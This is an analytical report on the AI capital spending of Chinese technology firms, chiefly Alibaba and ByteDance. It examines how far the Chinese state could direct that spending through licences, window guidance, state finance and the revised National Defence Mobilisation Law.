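# Capital spending of Chinese technology giants on AI and the state's leverage over it

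## How AI spending is counted and what means the state has over private firms

Four private companies pay for much of the computing power behind Chinese artificial intelligence. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business, ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, Tencent makes games and the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu built its business on search. They operate under a party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs. Officials license the firms' products, review their mergers and decide which foreign chips may enter the country. How far officials could direct the firms' spending towards a national project depends partly on what they can make a private company do and partly on the size and form of the spending, which is harder to establish than it appears from headlines.

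### Counting the money

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, data centres and land. The company spreads the cost over the years it uses the asset. Capex excludes running costs such as electricity, rent and salaries, including those at AI laboratories, and it also excludes most research. Analysts still watch capex because hardware is the largest part of AI spending for hyperscalers, which are companies that build and run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers.

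Reported capex also includes much spending that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses, office towers and land. Accounting rules do not require firms to report AI spending separately. Even a perfect count of servers would not settle how much to attribute to AI, because the same machine can rank advertisements and run a chatbot at different times of day.

Outside estimates also depend on which companies they include. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) cites a forecast by researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University that China's leading technology companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, 179.9 billion more than the year before. That group includes the three big state-owned telecoms operators, so the total overstates private firms' AI investment by the operators' share.

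Capital spending figures also depend on when a company counts its purchases. It can report the value of assets it received in a quarter or the cash it paid for assets in that quarter, and the two can differ widely. If a firm receives 12 billion yuan of servers in December and pays the supplier in March, the spending appears in the fourth quarter under the first measure but in the following quarter under the second. A jump or slump in one quarter may therefore reflect a delivery schedule or a supplier's payment terms, and it is easy to mistakenly compare one firm's deliveries with another's payments.

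Free cash flow is cash from operations minus payments for capital expenditure (capex) and, in some companies' definitions, a few other items. It shows roughly what a business has left after investing. It also reflects some spending that capex misses, such as prepayments for computing power, which some firms, including Tencent, book under operations. A firm with 50 billion yuan of operating cash in a quarter and 30 billion of capex payments has free cash flow of 20 billion. If it also prepays 10 billion for computing power and books that under operations, operating cash falls to 40 billion and free cash flow to 10 billion, while capex stays at 30 billion.

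Capital spending figures can leave out leases in a similar way. Tencent reports under international accounting standards, which group most lease payments with debt repayments. Alibaba and Baidu report under American standards, which group payments on ordinary leases with operating costs. Neither set of standards includes lease payments in the cash-flow line for buying equipment. A firm may still count leased assets in its own headline figure, which is a reason to check how it defines that figure.

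Capital expenditure also understates the computing power available to Chinese companies that rent servers abroad. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, the servers' owner records the capital expenditure and the Chinese company records an operating expense, even though it can train models on those machines. The understatement grows when export controls make it easier to rent good chips abroad than to buy them at home.

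ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish quarterly accounts, and outsiders know its capex only from press reports that cite unnamed people. These reports mostly describe budgets, which may change from one month to the next, and no public accounts later show whether ByteDance spent the money.

In late 2026 a US dollar bought about 6.7 yuan. This section and later ones use that rate for all conversions from yuan, including those for earlier years, so that changes in the dollar figures reflect changes in spending. As a result, some sums look larger than they did in the news at the time. Alibaba's early 2025 plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years comes to $57 billion at this rate, compared with about $53 billion at the rate when it was announced.

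### Three degrees of direction

State control over company budgets comes in three degrees. The mildest is a veto, which stops a firm from buying a certain chip or completing a certain deal but lets it keep the money and decide what to do with it. The next is steering, where the firm still sets its budget but officials influence what it buys, for instance Huawei's chips in place of Nvidia's. The strongest is command, where a firm has to fund a project it would not have chosen.

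Telling these apart takes some care. A veto on foreign chips works as steering if domestic ones are for sale, and simply as a cut if they are not. Command is the hardest to prove, because it turns on what the firm would have done otherwise. Companies in China often announce investments in the language of state plans, and an announcement of that kind is weak evidence that anybody forced them. The size of the budget before and after, and the use of the money, are better evidence. A national AGI effort, in the sense of a programme that has artificial general intelligence as its stated goal and in which the state decides where firms' money, chips or staff go, would need command, or else steering so heavy that the difference hardly mattered. (Artificial general intelligence, AGI, here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work; definitions vary.)

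### The organs and the programme

Four bodies come up repeatedly below. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, drafts the five-year plans and has a say in large investment projects, including data centres. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and decides which AI services companies may offer to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) licenses telecoms and data-centre operators and is responsible for the chip industry. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, ranks above the ministries. It sets research priorities and publishes very little about its work.

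These bodies overlap. Seven agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the planning ministry and the industry ministry, jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025). Cheng and Lim describe a chain in which the party leadership sets the direction, the State Council (the cabinet) turns it into targets, and provinces and cities carry them out, largely with subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Firms, in turn, help shape the rules.

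The party calls the concentration of state, company and research resources on a chosen technology the "new whole-nation system". The old version produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite when the state owned practically every participant, but the new one has to draw in private companies with shareholders. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that Xi Jinping urged a nationwide mobilisation for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The plan for 2026 to 2030 also combines state direction with reliance on companies. NPC Observer's Chinese text of the plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), includes chapter headings on tackling core technologies, strengthening the leading role of enterprises in innovation, and improving the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

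MERICS, a German research institute, found that state support has so far been heaviest in semiconductors, while big technology companies developed the software frameworks and AI models received much less direct help. The national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third, or 683 billion ($102 billion) altogether. The notable direct subsidy for models was local vouchers covering 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing costs. These matter to start-ups but are too small to make much difference to Alibaba. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at 500 million yuan ($75 million) a year for all companies combined.

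### What each instrument can compel

| Instrument | What officials can do with it | Degree of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Product licences | Withhold or withdraw permission to offer a service | Veto |
| Antitrust law | Block a merger; fine a firm, normally up to 10% of a year's sales | Veto |
| Import approvals | Stop chips at the border, or admit them on conditions | Veto, sometimes steering |
| Data-centre approvals | Refuse a site or its power supply, or set terms for the equipment | Veto, sometimes steering |
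| Window guidance | Tell managers informally what to buy, drop or delay | Potentially all three |
| Party committees | Bring party policy to managers and report back | Weak steering |
| Golden shares | Vote on a subsidiary's board or block certain decisions there | Veto inside the subsidiary |
| State banks, funds and subsidies | Make a favoured investment cheaper | Steering |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law | Take over equipment and premises after a mobilisation decision | Command over assets |

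Window guidance means informal instructions from officials to companies, usually unpublished and without a stated legal basis. It has force because the state also holds the other powers listed in the table. For example, a company that ignores a call from the planning ministry may later need that ministry's approval for a data centre. There is often no document, so outsiders learn of the guidance from leaks, and nobody knows how much goes unreported.

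Party committees have a narrower formal role in private firms than in state-owned enterprises, where they discuss major decisions before the board takes them. Under party rules, committees in private firms promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, but they have no formal vote on investment. Individual committees may have more influence than the rules give them, especially where a senior executive is also the party secretary.

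A golden share is a small state shareholding, typically 1% of a subsidiary, that carries a board seat or a say over certain decisions. Cheng and Lim found that the state usually holds minority stakes in AI firms and exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares, while founders and managers run the business. They conclude that the relationship is more collaborative than the usual picture of command and control suggests. However, their evidence consists largely of corporate constitutions, contracts and policy documents, and they acknowledge that public information does not capture every channel. Window guidance would not appear in such documents. Their finding is still useful evidence about formal rights, because a minority investor with one director has no formal power to set the parent company's budget.

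The state has less financial leverage over these firms than over most. Besides the chip funds, it has a guidance fund under the planning ministry, which officials expect to attract nearly one trillion yuan ($149 billion) of regional and private capital, according to China Banking News. State banks also dominate lending. But a company that can pay for its servers from its own cash flow has little need for state funds or bank loans, and the threat of withholding credit is effective only once its spending exceeds its earnings.

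### The mobilisation law

None of the peacetime instruments in the table contains a published power to order a private company to fund a project. The National Defence Mobilisation Law comes closest. The legislature passed it in 2010 and revised it on 28 August 2026, with effect from 1 October. The original, in Lexis China's English text, *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), lets the legislature's standing committee decide on national or regional mobilisation if sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. It also has a full chapter on requisitioning civilian resources. The Library of Congress (2010), citing a report by the broadcaster New Tang Dynasty Television, added that a mobilisation commission could issue directives to businesses while mobilisation was in force.

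The revised text, in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), adds threats to "development interests" as a ground for mobilisation. If a threat is direct and immediate, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act first and report to the standing committee at the same time. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks the wording could allow Beijing to invoke the law short of war. This would be only partly new, since Thorne (2024), in *China’s National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the system already covered non-war emergencies and privately owned resources. Mobilisation is still officially defined as converting economic and social strength into "national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises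 defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). A race for AGI on commercial or scientific grounds would not obviously fit that definition, but "development interests" is vague enough that a determined leadership could argue that it fits.

The April 2026 draft revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. Governments at county level and above may requisition them once mobilisation has begun and stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. The armed forces submit the request and the government carries it out. Afterwards the government must return what it took and compensate the owner for direct losses. The final law adds expropriation. Kwiatkowski explains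 in *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that requisition is temporary use, whereas under expropriation the state keeps the property. 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026) covers a November 2026 lecture for residents and company heads in Nanjing. The lecture gave vehicles, sites and equipment as examples of what the state may take, and listed household necessities and the essentials of care homes among the exemptions.

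Servers are equipment and a data centre is a facility, so both fit the definition, which does not include money. On this reading, the state could take over Alibaba's existing machines in China after a mobilisation decision, but it could not physically seize machines that a firm rents in Malaysia. The chapter also gives the state no evident power to make Alibaba spend next year's capex on a project of the state's choosing. Two other provisions in the draft make that limit less clear. One allows controls on whole industries, including finance and information networks, along with unspecified "other special measures". The other obliges adults of working age to perform defence service if called upon and lifts the age limits for people with special skills, which could apply to engineers.

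Organisations have lighter duties before any mobilisation. They must supply accurate data for surveys of what the country could mobilise, which might well come to include computing capacity. The planning ministry and military departments also draw up a catalogue of construction projects and products that must meet defence requirements. If certain kinds of data centre are on that catalogue, their owners must design them to meet military needs. This would let the state steer their construction without an emergency.

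Analysts differ on how much the revision changes. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, concludes in *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) that the system is not radically different but that the ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly is considerably greater. Hoffman goes further in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, arguing from the draft that an AI model such as Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, is now a "mobilizable asset" and that readiness for military use is a permanent condition. The articles she relies on do extend stockpiling and priority supply to data and software, and the final law keeps them. They apply to firms with military production tasks and to those firms' suppliers. They give the state a real claim on what a company already has, but fall far short of giving it power over the company's investment budget.

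The state also has more legal authority over private firms than it can readily use in practice. China has roughly 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, cited by Domino Theory, calculated that its industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. In an article, Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, blamed the shortfall mostly on the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. A cluster of AI chips is harder to hand over than drones because it is of little use without the engineers who keep it running.

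## Alibaba: from a 380 billion yuan plan to a possible cut

In late February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Outsiders can compare its spending with that promise because the company publishes quarterly accounts. By September 2026 its spending was well ahead of schedule. Two months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its longer-term plans might shrink.

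### The pledge and what came before it

The 380 billion yuan was more than Alibaba had spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the previous ten years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Its average spending on them was therefore below 38 billion yuan a year. Alibaba's total capex from April to June 2025 alone was 38.7 billion yuan.

Spending had already begun to rise before the pledge. In Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results*, the chief financial officer, Toby Xu, put capex on AI and cloud infrastructure at about 120 billion yuan for the four quarters to September 2025. Total capex in the last two of those quarters was 70 billion, so Alibaba must have spent roughly 50 billion or more on AI and cloud between October 2024 and March 2025, or about 25 billion a quarter. The pledge works out at just under 32 billion a quarter,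 perhaps 25% more than Alibaba was already spending. Commercial plans could easily explain that increase, though the figures cannot rule out official encouragement.

The gap between Alibaba's operating and free cash flow is mostly spending on equipment, so it roughly shows the longer trend in its capital spending. From April to September, the gap was 34 billion yuan in 2024, 71 billion in 2025 and 118 billion in 2026.

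On the results call of November 2025, nine months after the pledge, Alibaba's managers said that investment under the 380 billion yuan plan was not keeping up with demand and that they might raise it, according to the summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They expected AI computing power to remain scarce for another two or three years. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* adds that any increase would depend on the supply chain as well as on demand.

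In September 2026, Alibaba set a bigger target at the Apsara Conference, its annual cloud event: more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. A gigawatt is about the electrical output of one large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centres by power because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. The target covers a longer period than the 380 billion yuan pledge and measures capacity instead of spending, so Alibaba could miss it and still keep the pledge.

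### Six quarters of spending

| Quarter ending | Capex (billion yuan) | Running total from April 2025 | Share of 380 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 | 18% |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 99.2 | 26% |
| March 2026 | 26.9 (unconfirmed) | 126.1 | 33% |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 193.8 | 51% |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 244.2 | 64% |

Four of the six figures match company filings: the September 2025 announcement, Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) and its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), which covers both June quarters. The September 2026 figure comes from a wire report of the results, 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The March 2026 figure is less certain, but the other five quarters alone add up to 217 billion yuan, or 57% of the pledge.

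On these numbers, Alibaba spent about 244 billion yuan ($36 billion), or 64% of the pledge, in half the time. Capex fell in each of the first four quarters, and the total reached almost exactly a third of the pledge after a third of the period. Alibaba then spent 118 billion yuan in six months, nearly as much as in the whole year before. To reach 380 billion by March 2028, it needs to spend only about 23 billion a quarter, less than in any quarter in the table.

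The 64% rests on two assumptions. One is that the count starts in April 2025, which is convenient because Alibaba's financial year begins then, but Alibaba made the pledge in February. Counting from January would add a quarter's spending and leave five quarters remaining instead of six.

The other assumption is that all capex counts towards the pledge, which covers only AI and cloud infrastructure. Alibaba also runs supermarkets and a logistics business, and it builds offices. Its free cash flow figure gives a rough check on office building, because Alibaba does not subtract spending on land and construction for office campuses when calculating it. In the June and September quarters of 2026, the gap between operating and free cash flow was within about 0.3 billion yuan of total capex, so Alibaba probably did little office building in those quarters, though an adjustment for merchants' deposits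 could be hiding some. The check does not identify spending on warehouses, shops or non-AI servers.

### Why the bill rose in 2026

Alibaba's capex in the September 2026 quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier. 东方财富网 reports that the company gave four reasons: it was expanding its computing capacity faster, a range of chip components had become more expensive, it needed more CPUs for AI agents, and its purchases fluctuate from quarter to quarter.

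Central processors for AI agents are a fairly new item. AI accelerators do the arithmetic inside a model, but an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, also needs ordinary central processors to open files, run code and query databases. Alibaba had already cited processors for agents, component prices and the timing of purchases as reasons for the 75% increase in the June quarter.

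Because components cost more, computing capacity grew more slowly than spending. Alibaba did not publish the size of the price effect. If, for example, the same equipment cost 20% more than a year earlier, the 50.5 billion yuan would buy what 42 billion bought before, and the real increase would be about a third, not 60%.

Purchase timing probably explains part of the jump in June and the decline afterwards. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) does not interpret the lower figure as a sign of weaker commitment. The average of the two quarters, 59 billion yuan, is a better guide to Alibaba's spending pace in mid-2026 than either figure alone.

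Alibaba did not include a government request among its reasons. A company would be unlikely to disclose one in its results, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none. Still, customer demand and component prices explain the increase reasonably well on their own.

### Profit, cash flow and reserves

Capex reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. A rough estimate of Alibaba's quarterly depreciation charge, taken from the difference between its profit measures before and after depreciation, rose from 6.9 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 11.8 billion a year later. Capex in the later quarter was 67.7 billion yuan, so most of the cost has yet to appear in profits.

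Running costs reduce profits immediately. Alibaba's AI laboratories and applications, including its Qwen models and chatbot, lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, up from 3.2 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed this to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the chatbot for its users. Group net income fell 75% to 10.4 billion yuan. Alibaba's adjusted net income, which excludes investment gains and certain other items, fell 38% to 20.7 billion.

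Net income more than tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the next quarter, but 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) shows that interest and investment gains came to 73.3 billion, more than the whole profit. Adjusted net income was 19.9 billion, a quarter less than analysts had expected but 92% more than a year earlier, when Alibaba was spending heavily on a price war in food delivery. The cloud and chip business earned 8.8 billion on the company's measure of operating profit, while the AI laboratories and applications lost 10.5 billion.

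The strain shows up in cash flow sooner than in profit. Alibaba's free cash flow was 11.3 billion yuan in the December quarter of 2025, but it was negative 44.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and negative 34.5 billion in the September quarter. Over those six months, operations brought in 38.6 billion yuan, about a third of capex. Chen (2026) reports in Yicai's *阿里最新财报* that smaller losses on fast delivery and larger prepayments from cloud customers held down the September quarter's outflow.

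Alibaba can afford this spending for some time. Its cash and other liquid investments fell from 597 billion yuan in March 2025 to 521 billion a year later and 475 billion in June 2026. They rose to 488 billion ($73 billion) in September only because Alibaba had sold about HK$80 billion of new shares in August. Without the nearly 70 billion yuan from that sale, they would have been close to 420 billion. These figures do not subtract Alibaba's debts.

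At the pace of those six months, Alibaba's reserves of 488 billion yuan would last about three years. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive before that, in the second half of 2028, but he also expects heavier investment in the meantime. Control over Alibaba's access to bank loans would therefore give officials only modest leverage for now. The company borrowed a net 11 billion yuan from banks in the June quarter of 2026, a small sum next to its reserves, and it could also raise money from shareholders in Hong Kong.

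### The warning of 19 November 2026

On the results call of 19 November 2026, Wu said that computing policies around the world had changed greatly and that, on a first assessment, Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt target and reduce capex somewhat. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reported the remarks. The immediate cause was a US rule, published three days earlier, that limits Chinese firms' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Alibaba was still assessing the effects, and Wu gave no new figure for capacity or spending.

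Wu also lowered expectations for cloud growth. Cloud revenue grew by 53% in the September quarter, and Alibaba had been aiming for about 50% in the following financial year. It now expects 30% to 45% next year and a return to 50% or more in 2028, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Wu said demand for computing power still exceeded supply, so the lower forecast reflects how much capacity Alibaba expects to have for sale.

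In the same call Wu said that Alibaba's investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. This is compatible with a cut in capex, because the possible cut is measured against a plan that runs to 2032. Alibaba could spend more in 2027 than in 2026 and still build less by 2032 than it had intended. It also looks likely to meet its 380 billion yuan pledge. If investment does peak then, Alibaba will spend far more than the 23 billion yuan a quarter still needed to meet the pledge, and the total will exceed the pledge even after a cut.

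Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by 凤凰网, saw the US rule as a delay that did not change their case for the shares. They thought scarcity might even support cloud prices and margins. Their view seems fair for the next two years if domestic chips arrive on time. If they do not, Alibaba will have the money for data centres but too few chips to put in them.

### T-Head's part in the spending

The timing of the peak follows from the production schedule of T-Head, Alibaba's chip design subsidiary. T-Head designs AI accelerators, central processors, storage chips and networking chips. By the end of 2025 its accelerators were in production at scale and, according to Alibaba, contributed "meaningfully" to the cloud business's supply. In the June quarter of 2026 Alibaba merged T-Head with its cloud division in its financial reporting. By then, more than 650 outside customers were using the chips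 through Alibaba Cloud.

T-Head's next accelerator, the Zhenwu V900, should go into mass production in the first quarter of 2027. 王 reports that it has three times the computing performance of the current M890 and that large clusters of it should be commercially available in the second quarter. Alibaba is also training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, which is a harder test of the hardware than serving chatbot users. Chinese developers had commonly trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run the trained models.

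Wu told investors that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). The domestic share of Alibaba's computing power will rise. After 2027 most of the company's additional AI computing power should come from T-Head, and Caixin reports that Alibaba will invest heavily in expanding production. Until then Alibaba faces a supply gap, because the US rule affects supply in 2027 and the new chips will reach large volumes only during 2027 and 2028.

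The switch will also change what the capex figures mean. T-Head belongs to the group, so the consolidated accounts exclude any profit it makes selling chips to Alibaba's cloud business. Its chips enter capex at roughly their production cost, whereas Nvidia accelerators enter at Nvidia's selling price. A fall in capex could then partly reflect cheaper chips rather than a smaller build-out. The computing power Alibaba gets for its money will depend on how T-Head's chips perform, since it would need more chips, buildings and electricity if they were weaker.

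T-Head may soon raise its own capital. Xu said on the November call that T-Head had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. If Alibaba keeps control, T-Head's capex will stay in the group's accounts, but outside shareholders will pay for part of it and have a claim on the profits.

More domestic chips would put more of Alibaba's computing power within reach of the Chinese state, which could not requisition machines rented abroad. But a US rule pushed Alibaba further toward domestic chips. Alibaba also had its own commercial reasons to develop chips, and it was already seeking a secure supply before the rule.

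### AGI as a company goal

Wu made AGI an explicit aim of Alibaba in February 2025. On a results call around the time of the 380 billion yuan pledge, he named the pursuit of AGI as the first objective of the company's AI strategy. At the Apsara Conference that September, he said AGI, by which he meant a system with people's general cognitive abilities, was certain to arrive and was only a beginning. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people in every respect.

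The chief executive made these statements to investors and customers, who reward ambition. How Alibaba allocates scarce chips is better evidence of its priorities. When an analyst asked about this in November 2025, managers said that continuing to improve the company's foundation models came first, according to Statementdog's summary. Running models efficiently for customers came second, with capacity allocated according to how valuable each customer was. This ranking is consistent with taking model research seriously, but better models also help sell cloud services, so it does not show that Alibaba would put AGI ahead of cloud sales if the two conflicted.

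Even after the US rule, Wu kept Alibaba's target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a 20% profit margin, and he has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, as 饶 reports. A national AGI effort could use the same engineers and machines, and its stated purpose would be close to Wu's. But whenever it took chips from paying customers, Alibaba would lose some of the revenue that is supposed to turn its cash flow positive in 2028.

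## ByteDance: the largest budget and the least disclosed

ByteDance, which publishes no accounts, probably has a larger computing budget than Alibaba. Reported figures for 2026 range from 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) to $70 billion.

### The reported budgets in order

There seems to be no usable public figure for ByteDance's spending in 2023. The brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated that the company spent 80 billion yuan in 2024, compared with 100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined (Ngo, 2024, *ByteDance leads China’s big tech spending with $11B in 2024*). It expected ByteDance to double its spending to 160 billion yuan in 2025, including 90 billion for computing power.

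Reuters reported a similar sum in January 2025, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI* (2025). Two people briefed on the matter said ByteDance had earmarked more than 150 billion yuan for the year. That December, the Financial Times put actual spending for 2025 at about 150 billion yuan and the plan for 2026 at 160 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). The Financial Times figure for 2025 is the closest in the series to a record of actual spending, though it also rests on anonymous sources.

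The plan for 2026 then grew quickly. On 9 May the South China Morning Post reported that it exceeded 200 billion yuan. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cited one source who attributed the rise to a growing commitment to AI and to higher memory chip prices, so part of the increase, as at Alibaba, came from paying more for the same equipment. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion that year.

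| Reported | Year covered | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2024 | 80 | 12 | Zheshang Securities | Estimate |
| January 2025 | 2025 | over 150 | over 22 | Reuters | Plan |
| December 2025 | 2025 | about 150 | about 22 | Financial Times | Spending, from unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | 2026 | 160 | 24 | Financial Times | Preliminary plan |
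| 9 May 2026 | 2026 | over 200 | over 30 | South China Morning Post | Revised plan |
| 27 May 2026 | 2026 | up to 469 | up to 70 | Bloomberg | Under discussion |
| August 2026 | 2027 | 670 | 100 | Bloomberg | Discussed, if business conditions hold |

The $70 billion may not cover the same spending as the earlier figures. Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) describes it as more than double the previous year's capital spending. But if ByteDance spent 150 billion yuan in 2025, $70 billion would be more than triple. Bloomberg's wording suggests that its sources put the 2025 total at up to $35 billion. The Financial Times and South China Morning Post figures may cover only AI infrastructure, in which case some of the jump in May comes from a wider definition.

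Headlines soon reported the spending under discussion as already decided, as in Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*. A figure of $89 billion has also circulated, but it is probably the same $70 billion in Singapore dollars. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) converts a ByteDance loan of $29.6 billion into S$37.6 billion, and at that rate $70 billion is S$89 billion.

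In November, IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, still described the larger budget, an investment of up to $70 billion, as central to ByteDance's plans. Nobody has reported how much of it the company had spent by then. Alibaba's capex in the four quarters to September 2026 was about 174 billion yuan. ByteDance's early May plan is slightly higher than that, and $70 billion is 2.7 times Alibaba's figure.

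### What the 160 billion yuan was for

The December 2025 plan is the only one with a reported breakdown for 2026. About 85 billion yuan ($13 billion), or 53%, was for AI processors. The other 75 billion presumably covered buildings, networking equipment and ordinary servers.

How much of the 85 billion yuan would go to Nvidia depended on whether Washington and Beijing both allowed sales of its H200 accelerator. The Standard reported that ByteDance was expected to order 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each if approval came, for a total of $400 million, or about 3% of the processor budget. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* cites a Reuters report of a far larger plan, to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if sales went ahead. That is more than the whole processor budget, so ByteDance would have had to raise it, which the Financial Times's sources said was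 possible if restrictions eased. The smaller figure may be for a first order and the larger one for the full year.

By May 2026 ByteDance had given domestic chips a larger share of its budget. Feng attributes this to geopolitical risk and Beijing's call to buy Chinese semiconductors. The shift is some evidence that the state steered the company's spending, but its size is unknown, and ByteDance had enough reason to diversify without being asked. The overall budget rose at the same time, so the state's preference affected what ByteDance bought without visibly reducing its total spending.

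### Profit, loans and outside pressure

ByteDance earns enough to pay for much of this spending itself. Bloomberg's sources put its 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion and expected that money to fund a large part of the spending. The technology news site The Information reported a lower figure, a net profit of $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. The two outlets may be using different measures of profit. Either profit would cover the early May budget of $30 billion, but only 60% to 71% of a $70 billion budget.

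The cost of AI has begun to show in ByteDance's earnings. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by about 30% to $120 billion, slightly more than Meta's, while net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to about $20 billion. At that pace ByteDance would earn $40 billion in the year, $30 billion less than the larger budget. The cash shortfall would be smaller, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash.

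In September ByteDance arranged a loan of almost exactly that size. It first sought $20 billion, then increased the amount to $29.6 billion when banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan runs for three years, extendable to five, at 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, compared with 0.85 on the company's previous offshore loan (丁, 2026, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*). Its official purpose is general corporate use. ByteDance had also raised $6 billion by selling its games studio, Moonton.

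These terms leave Chinese state banks with little leverage over the company. Citigroup and JPMorgan, both American, coordinated the loan. Chinese banks joined the previous one, a $10.8 billion loan in 2024, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Officials could perhaps have told them to stay out this time, but ByteDance would still have had the $20 billion it first wanted even if a third of the money on offer had been withdrawn. Lenders will matter more if the company spends $100 billion in 2027, about two and a half times its current annual profit, or when it has to refinance the loan between 2029 and 2031.

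Pressure through the stock market is even weaker. ByteDance is not listed, so it has no public share price that a hostile announcement from Beijing could lower and no public shareholders to demand spending cuts. Private investors trade its shares, and CapLight, a firm that tracks such trades, values the company at $630 billion. A lower valuation would hurt the owners and employees who hold stock, but it would not reduce the cash ByteDance uses to pay for servers.

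The profits themselves are more exposed, because most of ByteDance's sales come from services that Chinese regulators can restrict or suspend. Douyin is still the largest source of revenue, and business abroad brought in only a little over 30% of the total in the first half of 2026. The state also holds 1% of one of the group's subsidiaries. An order against Douyin could shrink the AI budget within months, which gives officials a strong threat. They can use it to stop something much more easily than to run a research programme, since carrying out the threat would take away the money the programme needed.

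### Data centres abroad

ByteDance spends heavily outside China. In its January 2025 plan, it allocated roughly $11 billion, about half of the 150 billion yuan total, to AI infrastructure abroad, mainly data centres and networking equipment. The company also spent billions of dollars leasing foreign data centres, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips to train models and serve overseas customers. In late 2025 it was expected to lease more.

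The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone would cost more than the 160 billion yuan ByteDance first planned for 2026. ByteDance must therefore be spreading the cost over several years or sharing it with partners, so adding the full $25 billion to any one year's capex would be wrong.

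The Chinese government would find these assets harder to direct than a data centre at home. It cannot requisition them, and a local owner in Thailand answers to Thai courts and regulators. Money for the sites need not pass through China either, because ByteDance earns revenue and has borrowed dollars abroad. Officials could still put pressure on its managers in Beijing. Engineers can send a training job to a cluster in another country as easily as to one in the next province, so a company that agreed to work on a national project could use its foreign machines for it. The state would need the company's agreement, and the host country and the chip supplier would have to tolerate the work.

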